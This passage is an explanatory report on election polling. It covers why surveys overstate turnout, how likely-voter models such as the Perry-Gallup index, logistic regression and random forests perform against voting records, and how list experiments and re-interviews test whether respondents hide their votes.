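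Those 672 could be unregistered, or voters with a misspelled name or an old address. Turnout in the sample was 71% if they all count as non-voters and 82% if they are left out. Many analysts count unmatched people as non-voters, which exaggerates flake-out whenever a real voter goes unmatched. ANES calls leaving them out the most conservative treatment. If Focaldata counted unmatched people as non-voters, its 27% is too high by an unknown amount. Hertz (2021), in *Estimates of Youth Turnout Have Recently Diverged*, counted them as non-voters in the 2020 Cooperative Election Study and got a turnout rate for the under-30s that was 12 points away from another research centre's estimate.

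Discarding respondents who can't be matched to a voter file can also add error. When Pew Research Center did this to remove bogus respondents from a sample of online volunteers, the error rose slightly, because the matching mostly removed genuine people who had declined to give a name or address.

### Why nearly everyone says they will vote

Suppose 90% of a sample say they will vote and 65% of the population do. If people who answer polls are more likely to vote than other people, perhaps 80% of the sample will actually vote. That accounts for 15 points of the gap. The other 10 points come from respondents who said they would vote but didn't, either because they gave the respectable answer or because they misjudged themselves. Without individual voting records, a researcher knows only the 90% and the 65%, and can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains.

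A phone survey before Estonia's parliamentary election of March 2023 is a real case of this kind. Of 1,192 respondents, 91.6% said they would vote or already had. Turnout was 70.7%, after an adjustment to leave out Estonians living abroad. Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026), in *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, tried to divide up that 21-point gap using the survey, the census and official turnout by region. In simplified form, their fullest model makes three statements about each person:

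- The person votes if v + e > 0.
- The person answers the poll if s + u > 0.
- A person who answers claims to be a voter if v + b + e > 0.

Here v and s depend on age, gender, education, nationality and region, while e and u stand for everything else about the person. The term b is over-reporting. The correlation ρ between e and u is positive if people who are unusually willing to answer polls are also unusually likely to vote. The official totals give the true turnout, but a large b and a large ρ both raise the share of respondents who say yes, so it is hard to separate their effects using the data.

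The model therefore needs prior assumptions, which a Bayesian analysis states in advance and then updates with the data. Niitsoo and colleagues assumed that over-reporting was nine times more likely to be positive than negative, that response rates were probably low, and that ρ was probably above zero. The most likely value of ρ was then 0.4, or 0.6 when they added official turnout by age and gender. With looser assumptions, it fell to zero. The Estonian data therefore confirm a 21-point gap but provide little evidence about its causes.

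People who are harder to reach for a survey seem less likely to vote. After the 2020 election, ANES mailed a questionnaire to 8,000 addresses and sent a second round to those who had not replied. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) found in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* that 87.9% of those who answered the first mailing said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered only the second. If everyone who replied told the truth, the official turnout of 66.4% of eligible voters implies that about 42.4% of those who never replied voted.

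Of the respondents, 86.2% said they had voted, 20 points above the official figure. The gap is about as large as Estonia's, even though these respondents were reporting a past vote rather than predicting a future one. Adjusting for age, gender, race, ethnicity and education, much as a pollster would, lowered the figure only to 80.6%. Li and colleagues then assumed that voting had the same effect on willingness to reply in both mailings, so they could use the drop between the first and second to estimate how much people who didn't reply differed from those who did. This gave 66.5%, almost exactly the official figure.

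That result suggests that over-representation of voters explains nearly the whole gap, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.8% to 78.1%. The method estimates how many people would have claimed to vote if everyone had replied, so false claims would raise the estimate above 66.4%. The data are consistent with false claims adding as many as 12 points. The ANES records for 2024 offer some independent support because they don't rely on people's own reports of voting. Between 71% and 82% of the people ANES looked up had voted, while Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (2025) puts turnout among eligible Americans at about 62%. The ANES figures are unweighted, and many of the respondents had stayed with the study since 2016, so they probably overstate how over-represented voters are in an ordinary poll.

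Correcting for the missing non-voters did little to improve the estimates of vote share. The same method raised Trump's estimated share in 2020 from 41.6% to 42.8%, but his actual share was 46.8%.

Some respondents falsely say they voted because it is the respectable answer. In the 2008 ANES, 78% said they had voted, when actual turnout was 57%. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation: What Big Data Reveal About Survey Misreporting and the Real Electorate*, also checked other answers, including race and party, against the records and found misreporting only where one answer was more socially desirable. Faulty records alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Rogers, in *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, had campaign callers rate how likely people who had just promised to vote were to do so. Those rated 100% likely were twice as likely to vote as those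 rated unlikely, and the callers picked up signs of both uncertainty and deception.

Honest misjudgement is harder to explain. Rogers and Aida suspected that people forget their own habits when they predict their behaviour, so in Wisconsin they randomly chose half the respondents to recall the April election first. Of that group, 80.4% predicted correctly, compared with 80.3% of the others. Predictions in 2008 also didn't improve as election day approached, as they should have if the mistakes came from predicting too far ahead.

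### People who say no and vote

Social pressure cannot explain flake-in, where people say they won't vote and then do, because "no" is the less respectable answer. Some of these people may be hidden voters trying to get off the phone. Rogers and Aida reasoned that, if so, people who said "will not vote" should turn out more than people who said "50-50". In 2008 they turned out less, at 54.7% against 66.7%, which rules out evasion as the main motive but not as an occasional one. Among Wisconsin respondents who had voted in both earlier elections, 81.8% of those who said no voted, against 73.3% of the "50-50" group, but the groups had only 110 and 60 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

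They thought it more plausible that people underestimate how much a campaign, or seeing friends vote, will move them. Flake-in was highest in the presidential election, which fits this explanation, but the three surveys differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. Some regular voters may also say they won't vote to express disgust with politics.

Forecasters also need to know whom these people supported, but the 2008 interviewers ended the call as soon as someone answered "50-50", "will not vote" or "don't know". Forecasters can therefore estimate w from these surveys, but not the difference in preferences that multiplies it. Surveys in which everyone was asked whom they preferred suggest that this difference is unstable. According to Good Authority, non-voters had consistently told pollsters that they preferred Democrats until 2024, when they leaned towards Trump but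 still preferred Democrats in the other contests on the same ballot.

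## How turnout models work and how they perform against voting records

Rogers and Aida predicted turnout best when they combined people's voting records with whether those people said they would vote. Turnout models combine this kind of evidence. Some are scoring rules simple enough to apply by hand, and others are statistical models that researchers fit to the voting records of an earlier election.

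### The Perry-Gallup index

Paul Perry of Gallup devised the best-known scoring rule in the 1950s and 1960s. The pollster asks seven questions and gives a point for each answer typical of a voter, such as having thought "quite a lot" or "some" about the election, to produce a score from 0 to 7. People too young to have voted before get one extra point at ages 20 and 21 and two at 18 and 19. Anyone who is unregistered or says they definitely will not vote scores zero.

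Keeter and Igielnik checked each question against the 2014 voting records of 2,424 people who said they were registered. The table shows how many people voted among those who gave the strongest answer and among those who gave the weakest.

| Question | Strongest answer | Voted | Weakest answer | Voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to vote? | Definitely will | 77% | Definitely will not | 15% |
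| Your chance of voting, from 1 to 10 | 9 or 10 | 75% | 1 or 2 | 8% |
| Thought given to the election | Quite a lot | 82% | None | 29% |
| Follow public affairs | Most of the time | 78% | Hardly at all | 30% |
| How often do you vote? | Always | 82% | Seldom | 17% |
| Voted in 2012, by own account | Yes | 70% | No | 17% |
| Ever voted in this precinct | Yes | 70% | No | 26% |

On every question, the strongest and weakest answers separate voters from non-voters, but few people give the weakest answers. Only 9% said they would probably or definitely not vote, but 37% had no record of voting. The scoring also loses information by giving no point to people who had thought "only a little" about the election, although 55% of them voted.

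To turn scores into a forecast, the pollster estimates turnout and keeps that share of the sample, starting with the highest scores. In the 2014 sample, 48% scored 7 and 15% scored 6. A pollster who expected 60% to vote would keep all the sevens and count each six as 0.8 of a person to make up the other 12%. Among the sevens, 83% voted, compared with 63% of the sixes. But 22% of the people who voted had scored 5 or less, so the cut-off excluded them. Trussler points out that 11% of those who scored zero voted, and that people who scored 4 were less likely to vote than people who scored 3.

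### Counting people whole or in fractions

An invented sample of 100 people shows how the cut-off and probabilistic methods can name different winners:

| Group | People | Chance of voting | Expected votes | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 40 | 95% | 38 | 48% |
| Possible | 30 | 60% | 18 | 52% |
| Unlikely | 30 | 20% | 6 | 60% |

Expected turnout is 62 people. With a cut-off, the pollster keeps that many, taking all 40 in the likely group and 22 of the 30 in the possible group. A has 19.2 supporters in the likely group and 11.4 among those kept from the possible group, for a total of 30.6 out of 62 (49.4%). With the probabilistic method, A has 18.2 expected votes from the likely group, 9.4 from the possible group and 3.6 from the unlikely group, for a total of 31.2 out of 62 (50.3%).

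The same answers and turnout estimate give B a 1.2-point lead with the cut-off and A a 0.6-point lead with the probabilities. The 38 people the cut-off drops would cast 10.8 of the 62 votes, and about 56% of those votes would go to A.

The probabilistic method gives the right answer here because the example supplies the right probabilities, but in practice its accuracy depends on how well those probabilities are estimated. If only 10% of the unlikely group actually voted, A's share would fall to 49.8% and B would win.

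### Fitting a model to voting records

The usual tool is logistic regression. Researchers take a survey from a past election, find out from the voter file who voted, and look for the numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on that best reproduce the record in the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here p is a person's chance of voting and each x is something known about them, such as an answer or their age group. A positive b raises p and a negative b lowers it, and the formula keeps p between 0 and 1. In the next election, the pollster asks the same questions and applies the old b's to the new answers. According to Keeter and Igielnik, CBS News has used a variation of this method for decades.

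Trussler's course text fits such a model to Cooperative Election Study data on the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The model predicts turnout from sex, race, age group, registration, education and whether the person voted in that year's primary. It gives a registered 30-year-old white woman with some college education an 81% probability of voting if she skipped the primary and 98% if she voted in it. A retired white man with a degree has a 96% probability even if he skipped the primary.

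Random forests do the same job with fewer assumptions. A single decision tree splits the sample on whichever variable best separates voters from non-voters, then splits each resulting group in the same way until the groups are fairly uniform. It might divide people by whether they voted in 2010, then divide only those who did not by age. A random forest grows many such trees and averages their predictions. Each tree uses a random part of the sample and a random choice of variables at each split. The forest can detect that an answer predicts turnout more strongly for some kinds of people than for others, which the basic logistic formula cannot do unless the researcher adds a term for it. Random forests can also overfit, which means they fit chance patterns in one sample that do not hold in others.

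Any of these models can include recorded vote history. Among the 2014 respondents, 84% of those with a record of voting in 2010 voted, compared with 36% of those without one. Campaign pollsters often buy commercial voter files that already include a turnout score between 0 and 1 for each person. Vendors build these scores from past votes and demographic facts using logistic regression or random forests, according to Echelon Insights (2017), a Republican polling firm.

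Matching respondents to the right records is difficult, and the records themselves are incomplete. Keeter and Igielnik cite an estimate that commercial files miss at least 11% of adults. People who move often or have low incomes are especially likely to be missing.

### Pew's test on the 2014 House vote

Keeter and Igielnik compared these methods on the same people. Members of Pew's panel answered the seven questions and gave their voting preference between 9 September and 3 October 2014, then answered again after the November election. The researchers analyzed those who took part both times, said they were registered and could be matched to a voter file. In this group, 63% had a record of voting, but 75% said they had voted.

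The benchmark was the preference that verified voters stated in September, 49% Republican to 46% Democratic, so a perfect turnout model would have produced a 3-point Republican lead from the September interviews. Using this figure instead of the election result excludes later changes of mind, which added about 2 points to the Republican lead. The sample also seems to have been politically representative, because verified voters reported after the election that they had split 51% to 45%, almost exactly like the country.

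Without a turnout model, the September poll showed Democrats leading by 4 points among all registered voters. That was 7 points from the benchmark, because 73% of Republican supporters later voted, compared with 61% of Democratic supporters.

The researchers tried 16 variations. The table gives the Republican lead for 15 of them, calculated from rounded percentages, and negative numbers are Democratic leads. Every cut-off kept 60% of the sample.

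| Model | Seven questions only | Demographics and politics added | Vote history added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry-Gallup index, cut-off | 0 (47–47) | not tested | +1 |
| Logistic regression, cut-off | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Logistic regression, probability weights | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Random forest, cut-off | +1 | +7 | +6 |
| Random forest, probability weights | +1 | +6 | +3 |
| Commercial turnout score, probability weights | | | +4 |
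| **Benchmark** | **+3** | **+3** | **+3** |

The five models missed the benchmark by an average of 3.4 points with the seven questions alone and 1.8 points with vote history. The choice between a cut-off and weights mattered less. For a given set of variables, it never changed the lead by more than 3 points and often did not change it at all.

A pollster could not have identified the best model from the demographics of the electorate it produced. Keeter and Igielnik found that the methods gave similar proportions by sex, race and age, all close to those of the verified voters, but the forecasts ranged from a 2-point Democratic lead to a 7-point Republican one. The models differed in which members of each group they counted as voters. People who had voted in 2010 preferred Republicans by 51% to 45%, while those with no record of voting that year preferred Democrats by 55% to 36%.

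The Perry-Gallup forecast of a tie also depended on the researchers' choice of cut-off. Keeping 50% of the sample instead of 60% would have given a 3-point Republican lead, matching the benchmark, and keeping 45% would have given a 5-point lead. A pollster in 2014 might well have chosen 50%, because about 36% of eligible adults voted, which is roughly half of registered voters if 70% of adults are registered. But 63% of this sample voted, since people who stay in a survey panel tend to vote. The 50% cut-off would have matched the benchmark by accident, because the many actual voters it dropped happened to be disproportionately Democratic.

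The researchers fitted the statistical models to the 2014 turnout records and then tested them on 2014, an advantage no pollster has before an election. For the random forest, they predicted each person's turnout using only trees grown without that person. This guards against overfitting to the sample, but it does not ensure that the model will work in a different kind of election. The Perry-Gallup index needed no 2014 records and, as Keeter and Igielnik note, had been accurate in many elections over several decades. The statistical models' results show that vote history helps predict who votes, but they overstate how much a pollster would gain by using a model fitted to one election in the next.

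### Tests on later elections

Pollsters without a voter file can still adjust for the groups that most often say they will vote and then don't. In *The Elusive Likely Voter*, Rentsch, Schaffner and Gross (2020) built a model that combines stated intention with demographic variables. They used Cooperative Election Study surveys going back to 2008 and chose variables that consistently predict both turnout and false claims of turnout. Focaldata's comparison for 2020 suggests why this should help, since young people who said they would vote did so far less often than old people who said the same. A model that includes age can discount young people's stated intentions more heavily.

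Rentsch and colleagues call this the "Perry-Gallup and Demographics" approach and conclude that it can make the bias and error from likely-voter models negligible. It costs pollsters almost nothing because they already collect the variables for weighting. Pew's test gives it some support. Adding demographic and political variables brought the logistic regression from 5 points off the benchmark to 1, but made the random forest worse.

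Even a perfect turnout model would leave every other error in the poll, as Chooi's test with validated voters showed for 2024.

Trussler trained a turnout model on the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections and tested it on 2024, classing the 60% of respondents with the highest predicted probabilities of voting as voters. When the model used only sex, race and age, 73% of the people it classed as voters did vote, as did 41% of those it classed as non-voters. Adding registration and education changed these figures to 93% and 6%. Part of that gain is probably automatic, because a person with no record in the voter file counts as both unregistered and a non-voter.

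The forecast improved much less than the classification. In the full weighted sample, Trump led Harris by 47.1% to 43.1%, an error of 2.5 points in Trump's favor compared with the national margin. Among the people predicted to vote by the model that used information on primaries, Trump had 46.8% and Harris 46.9%, an error of 1.6 points in Harris's favor. The model also left out about 11,600 of the 60,000 respondents because an answer was missing, and about 69% of them had voted. A model that classifies nine in ten people correctly can still forecast poorly if the people it misclassifies or leaves out lean toward one candidate.

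Turnout models also reduce a sample's effective size, because they discard some interviews and give others less weight. After ordinary weighting, Trussler's 60,000 interviews carried about as much information as a simple random sample of 19,200. The turnout model reduced this to 11,400 with the cut-off, which increased the margin of sampling error by about 30%, and to 12,200 with probability weights, which increased it by about 25%. Some of the increase came from the missing answers.

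### The same interviews, different electorates

In September 2016 the *New York Times* ran an experiment on the judgement that goes into a turnout model. Its poll with Siena College of 867 likely Florida voters put Hillary Clinton 1 point ahead of Donald Trump. The newspaper gave the raw data to four outside groups and asked each for its own estimate. The results ranged from a 4-point Clinton lead to a 1-point Trump lead. The newspaper's *How four pollsters, and The Upshot, interpreted 867 poll responses* (2016) sets out the groups' methods.

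| Analysts | Who counted as a likely voter | Clinton's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt, of a Democratic polling firm | Everyone except the 7% who said they were unlikely to vote | +4 |
| Charles Franklin, of the Marquette Law School Poll | People "almost certain" to vote | +3 |
| Patrick Ruffini, of Echelon Insights | Turnout scores from vote history | +1 |
| The New York Times and Siena College | Closest to Ruffini's approach | +1 |
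| Sam Corbett-Davies, Andrew Gelman and David Rothschild, academic and industry researchers | Vote history only, plus a model for new registrants | −1 |

The groups that relied on vote history got results more favorable to Trump than those that relied on what respondents said. Trump won Florida by about 1 point, but the interviews took place seven weeks before the election, so the lowest estimate's closeness to the result does not prove that its method was best.

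The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the turnout model, because the analysts weighted the sample differently too. In *Trump +1 in Florida*, Gelman (2016) attributes his team's result mainly to adjusting for party registration, since the sample contained more registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters. He also thought the spread was less dramatic than it looked, because the five estimates have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the margin, or about 1 point on each candidate's share. But this spread is in addition to sampling error, since all the analysts used the same interviews.

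Later reanalyses found larger effects. In October 2024, the political scientist Josh Clinton reweighted a single poll in defensible ways and moved the margin between Harris and Trump by 8 points (Clinton 2024, *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*). Morris (2026) reran the Strength In Numbers/Verasight polls from May to July 2026 with different benchmarks for party identification, and the Democrats' lead in House voting intention ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points. Those choices concern the whole population and come before pollsters estimate who will vote.

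The Wisconsin Democratic primary for governor in August 2026 was a harder test, since few people vote in primaries. The final polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, and she lost by about 1. Morris (2026) examined one of the polls, by the firm State Navigate, and found that the poll's published weights changed almost nothing. The sample already matched the firm's targets, but those targets described a much younger electorate than the one that votes in an August primary.

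When Morris weighted one pollster's interviews to match a voter-file profile of an August primary electorate, the error on the margin fell from about 24 points to about 10. Candidates had entered and left the race in the final week, so some of the remaining error may have been a real change of opinion. Weighting the sample to the ideological mix in past exit polls moved the margin by about 11 points, even after Morris had adjusted its demographics and party balance.

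The campaign of Hong's rival, Crowley, had commissioned a PPP poll in which voters aged 18 to 45 made up 30% of the electorate. The Washington Examiner's *Did bad polls make DSA more appealing than it was?* recounts that the campaign itself objected on 5 August that this age group had been 14% of voters in the 2018 primary and 16% in 2022. It was also 15% of those who had already returned early ballots. Past turnout was a better guide than the poll's sample, and the early ballots confirmed before the vote that the past pattern still held.

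### When the next electorate differs from the last

A model trained on past voters is reliable only where past patterns still hold. Keeter and Igielnik mention Republican pollsters who underestimated Black turnout in 2012. Even the political difference between voters and non-voters can reverse. In Trussler's data, 39.5% of voters and 44.7% of non-voters approved of President Obama in 2014. The gap had closed completely by 2020, when Trump was president, and in 2024, 43.3% of voters but only 36.0% of non-voters approved of President Biden. A pollster who had learned from 2014 that a stricter cut-off removes Democrats would have been wrong in 2024.

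Forecasters who average polls face the same problem because they often have to convert polls of registered voters into estimates for likely voters. Silver explains in *What Trump's latest slump means for the midterms* that Republicans' turnout advantage in midterms stopped being reliable as Democrats gained the college graduates who vote most regularly. An adjustment based on the old pattern would move each poll in the wrong direction.

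Models based on vote history can also miss the differential turnout that Galam's model describes. In the invented sample of 100, suppose that A's supporters in the possible group vote at 70% and B's at 50%, instead of both at 60%. A's lead then grows from 0.6 points to 5.5, although about as many people vote as the model predicted. If both candidates' supporters had similar voting records, a model that uses only those records would assign them all a 60% chance of voting.

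Polls underestimated the Democrats' winning margins in the 2025 governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia. The polling average had Mikie Sherrill ahead by 3 points in New Jersey, and she won by 13. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger led by 10 and won by about 15. According to Newser's *Pollsters Didn't See the Democratic Wave Coming*, which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting, analysts partly blamed models that relied on recent elections in which few Democrats had voted.

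However, Morris (2026) checked the voter file and found that people switching parties contributed more to the Democrats' gains than changes in who voted. Pollsters therefore cannot infer the size of the turnout error from the size of the Democratic gain. The turnout models could still have been wrong, because a poll can record a switcher's new preference correctly and still give too little weight to Democrats who vote irregularly.

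The usual reply is that people's enthusiasm can reveal a change that their records cannot. If A's supporters in the possible group are unusually keen this year, more of them should say they will definitely vote. This worked well in 2026. By July, Morris (2026) had found in *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* that people who said they were most likely to vote favoured the Democrats more strongly than other adults did. In his September and October polls, those who said they would definitely vote preferred Democrats by 15.2 points, and the projected House result was a Democratic win by 14 points. Morris found that the models that relied most on vote history seemed to be the most wrong in the same election.

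The same question would have misled a pollster in 2014. Among Pew's respondents who said they would definitely vote, Democrats led 48% to 46%, but verified voters preferred Republicans by 3 points. Only 77% of the "definite" voters turned out, and those who stayed home were disproportionately Democratic. Filtering on this question made the margin 5 points too Democratic in one midterm and about 1 point in another, so the error is hard to correct with a constant adjustment.

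Other tests also gave mixed results. Patrick Murray, who ran the Monmouth University poll, had data from six states on how certain respondents said they were to vote and on other signs of likely voting. Adding the "definite voter" rule made the turnout model more accurate in only one of them, according to Daily Kos' *Polls of Only Self Described Definite or Certain Voters* (2022). Gallup tested its voter screen in the two governors' races of 2013 after performing poorly in 2012. The screen made the forecast more accurate in Virginia and less accurate in New Jersey, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Is it time to pull the plug on traditional polling?*, which argues for using vote history instead.

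Stated enthusiasm also changes with the news. After a good debate, a candidate's supporters may be more willing to say they will definitely vote, so the candidate gains among likely voters without winning anyone over. If the excitement fades before election day, the poll will have recorded a change in mood that had no effect on the result.

Trussler prefers to measure enthusiasm by whether people voted in that year's primary, which does not depend on what they say. The model estimates from earlier elections how much a primary vote raises the chance of voting in November. A party's supporters therefore get higher turnout probabilities in years when they vote heavily in the primaries. Trussler advises against including party identification in the model, even though it slightly improves the classification, because it would carry over the partisan turnout gap of past elections and hide a new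 one.

In the 2024 test, adding primary votes barely improved the classification, reducing the share of predicted non-voters who voted from 6.3% to 5.9%. The change is a poor measure of the method's value, because the method is meant to detect differences between the parties, and a small number of voters can matter if nearly all of them are on one side. Primary turnout is also distorted by competition, since a party with a close nomination contest draws more voters than one with an unopposed incumbent, regardless of voters' enthusiasm for the general election.

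In countries without public voting records, pollsters cannot fit any of these models to individuals. The models that Niitsoo and colleagues applied to Estonia don't require individual records, but they do require official turnout figures, so they are mainly practical after an election. A pollster could apply the resulting rates to the next election, but would then be assuming, like an American pollster using an old turnout model, that past patterns still hold.

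## Experiments and re-interviews that test whether people hide their vote

A turnout model can only weight the preferences that people state, and some voters may hide theirs. The secret ballot makes it hard to measure how often they do, so researchers compare answers to two kinds of question, or answers from the same people before and after an election.

### Why people might hide a vote

The best-known theory is the spiral of silence, which the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out in a 1984 book. People who believe they are outnumbered fear isolation and keep quiet. Their silence makes their side look smaller than it is, so more of them fall silent. Urquizu Sancho (2005) writes in *El voto oculto en España* that such people answer "don't know" in surveys to hide their view. Because people respond to how popular a view seems, even supporters of a winning party may keep quiet if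 public debate runs against it.

Social desirability bias is the broader tendency to give answers that make one look good. Coppock (2017), in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, notes that the audience can be an interviewer, a relative within earshot, or the respondents themselves, who may not like to think of their choice as racist or sexist. American pollsters speak of the Bradley effect, in which voters claim to support a Black candidate and then vote for someone else, and British pollsters speak of "shy Tories".

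Both theories imply that mainly voters on one side hide their choice, and that how many do so changes with a party's reputation. A useful test has to distinguish people who are hiding a choice from people who are undecided.

### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a preference without asking any of them to admit it. Suppose researchers split 2,000 people at random into two halves. They show the first half three harmless statements and ask how many apply, but not which. The answers average 1.5. The second half also sees "I will vote for A", and the answers average 1.9. Because the split was random, the extra 0.4 should come from the added statement, so about 40% support A. If only 35% named A when asked directly, about 5% were hiding their choice.

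The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the other three. It doesn't protect anyone who would count all four statements, because that answer reveals their vote. Researchers therefore choose the three harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

Coppock ran such an experiment in an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 5,290 American adults in September 2016. The three ordinary statements were about voting to raise the minimum wage to $15, to repeal the health law known as Obamacare and to ban assault weapons. The fourth was about voting for Trump. The average counts were 1.548 without the Trump statement and 1.843 with it, which implies that 29.6% supported him. When asked directly, 32.5% of the same people had said they did. Concealment should have made the indirect estimate higher than the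 direct one, but it was slightly lower.

The estimate is imprecise, however. The standard error is 3.4 points for the list experiment and 0.8 for the direct question, so a list experiment would need about 18 times as many respondents to be as precise. The corrected figures in *Errata* are a difference of 3.0 points with a standard error of 3.3, which gives a 95% range for hidden Trump support of −9.5 to +3.5 points. Coppock can therefore rule out a hidden vote of 6 or 8 points, but not one of 2 or 3. The final national forecast he cites missed the margin by only 1.5 points, so a hidden vote too small for the experiment to detect could still have mattered.

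Another check was less reassuring. Among people who had openly chosen Trump, the list should have found 100% support, but it found 85.7%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Some of them must have miscounted, reacted to the longer list, or given a direct answer they didn't really mean. This gap lowers the list estimate for the whole sample by about 4.6 points, more than enough to explain why it came out below the direct one. The better guess at the hidden vote comes from everyone else, among whom the list found 3.3% support for Trump. That is about 2.2% of the whole sample, which is also compatible with zero.

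Coppock also looked for concealment in 25 comparisons, most of them by party, education, income, sex and race. After statistical adjustment, only one difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. It was among Hispanic respondents, and it was the opposite of what concealment would produce, with 26% support when asked directly and 9% by the list method. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 25 comparisons.

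In 2020, 93% of national polls overstated Democratic support. Boyle, Dayton and colleagues (2023), in *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys*, conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that Trump voters misreported their choice. They suggest that Trump's voters were more reluctant to take part in the polls. Chooi's test with the "not sure" answers suggests the same for 2024.

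### Interviewers and screens

If people are embarrassed to tell an interviewer which candidate they support, that candidate should poll better online. According to Coppock's summary, the pollster Kyle Dropp found in 2015 that Trump's support in the Republican primary was about 6 points higher online than in live interviews. Dropp's second study, during the general election campaign, found a much smaller gap, though some of it remained among wealthier and college-educated voters. Self-administered polls in 2016 also often showed more support for Trump than interviewer-administered ones, according to the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center.

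Non-response bias can produce the same gap if people willing to talk to an interviewer differ politically from those willing to fill in a form. Randomly assigning people to a phone call or a screen helps only if supporters of each candidate are equally likely to complete the interview. If Trump supporters hang up more often, the phone poll will show less support for him even if nobody lies.

Agreement between phone and online polls is also ambiguous, because respondents may be honest in both or embarrassed in both. Coppock accepts that his online experiment may be weak evidence about phone polls. But online polls did not predict a Trump victory either, so embarrassment in front of interviewers cannot fully explain the 2016 polling errors.

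### Hidden Trump supporters among the undecided

Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017), in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls*, reached the opposite conclusion from Coppock. They ran two national surveys between 5 and 25 October 2016, one online with 1,541 respondents and one by phone with 625. About 20% of respondents named neither Clinton nor Trump. The researchers also asked everyone which of the two they found more truthful, if they had to choose. Among people who had named Clinton or Trump, this answer matched the candidate they had named 97.5% of the time online and 94.1% by phone, so the researchers used it to guess how the others would vote.

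In the online survey, 42% chose Clinton, 34% Trump and 11% someone else, while 12% did not plan to vote. Clinton's 8-point lead fell to 4 points on the truthfulness question, as the same team explains in Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016* (2016). Because almost everyone answered that question, a 4-point lead means a split of about 52 to 48. Of the 24 points that had gone to neither candidate, roughly 14 therefore went to Trump and 10 to Clinton. Trump's 48% was within a point of his share of the two-party vote on election day.

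That match is partly luck, because half of the people whose preferences the researchers filled in had said they would not vote, and the calculation counts them as voters. The truthfulness question corrects for undecided voters and predicted abstainers at once, so the result does not show how much each correction contributed to the improvement.

Their other test compared Trump with Republican Senate candidates in the same state polls. In Arizona, an early October poll understated Trump's two-party share by 3.1 points and overstated Senator John McCain's by 2.2, a gap of 5.3 points. If the poll had reached too few Republicans, it should have understated both. Polls understated Trump relative to the Senate candidate in 10 of 14 states. That is suggestive, but if either direction were equally likely, this would happen in at least 10 of 14 states about 9% of the time. Polls from the last two weeks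 of the campaign showed no such pattern, which Enns and colleagues take to mean that the hidden supporters had declared themselves by then.

These respondents could equally have made up their minds by then. Enns and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, and they offer an explanation that doesn't involve shame. After weeks of bad news about Trump, some people who would eventually vote for him may have been thinking mostly of that news when the pollster called. McCain's voters had no such reason to hesitate about him.

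This also helps reconcile the two studies. Coppock's list asked whether people would vote for Trump if the election were held that day, so someone who merely leaned towards him could honestly leave the statement out, whereas the truthfulness question picks up leanings. Coppock estimated that about 7% of the people who named neither main candidate were secretly for Trump, and the top of the 95% range was only about a quarter. The truthfulness question gave a figure of nearly 60%. The surveys were a few weeks apart and both have weaknesses, but one would expect a gap this wide if most of these people were leaning towards Trump and few were hiding a decision. The leaning is still useful to a forecaster, since it showed in early October which way the undecided were likely to vote.

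### Argentina, before and after the primary

Interviewing the same people again after the vote seems a more direct test. In Argentina's compulsory primaries on 11 August 2019, each of the main parties had only one presidential candidate, so the vote served as a rehearsal for the election. President Mauricio Macri's challenger was Alberto Fernández, whose running mate, former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, was divisive and faced corruption charges. The polling firm Elypsis forecast that Macri would win by one point, but Alberto Fernández won by 16.

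Makse had access to the firm's interviews with the same 1,900 people before and after the primary. About 18% reported a vote that differed from their earlier answer.

| Answer before the primary | Later said: Fernández | Later said: Macri | Later said: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández | 91% | 2% | 8% |
| Macri | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Roberto Lavagna, third candidate | 19% | 9% | 72% |
| Blank or spoiled ballot | 23% | 4% | 73% |
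| Don't know or another answer | 53% | 11% | 36% |

Makse attributes the changes to respondents hiding their vote and says that this could account for as much as 10 points of the miss. That size is plausible. If a poll had shown Fernández and Macri tied on 38%, with 10% for Lavagna and 14% undecided (invented figures), applying the percentages in the table would give Fernández a lead of about 11 points. Nearly 6 of those points would come from the undecided and 1 from Lavagna's supporters. Only about 3 would come from people switching between Macri and Fernández, the movement that most resembles a false answer. Whether hidden votes explain most of the shift therefore depends on whether people who said "don't know" were lying, which the table doesn't show.

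Real changes of mind explain many of the changed answers at least as well. If the 18% had been secret supporters of Kirchner, they should have liked her, but only 20% of them had a positive view of her and 48% had a negative one. Among people whose answers matched, 45% were positive. About a third of the changers had no opinion of Alberto Fernández, or would not give one, against 8% of the others. Some may have hidden their opinions of the candidates along with their vote, but they look more like moderates who were late to notice a new candidate. Makse concedes that the polls may have missed last-minute decisions. Among 16- to 30-year-olds, 33% changed their answers, compared with 10% to 13% in the older groups. Young people often have weaker attachments to parties, and it isn't obvious why they would be more ashamed of Kirchner than their parents were.

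Elypsis's polling method also makes shame a less likely explanation. Elypsis used automated calls to landlines and online volunteers recruited through Facebook, so respondents did not have to tell a human interviewer how they would vote.

Makse also treats the second answer as the true one, which is a problem because by then everyone knew Fernández had won by a wide margin, and some people like to say they backed the winner. If 3 in 100 respondents had voted for Macri but claimed Fernández, that alone would add 6 points to the apparent shift in the lead. The original poll would have been right about those people, and their false answer would have come after the vote.

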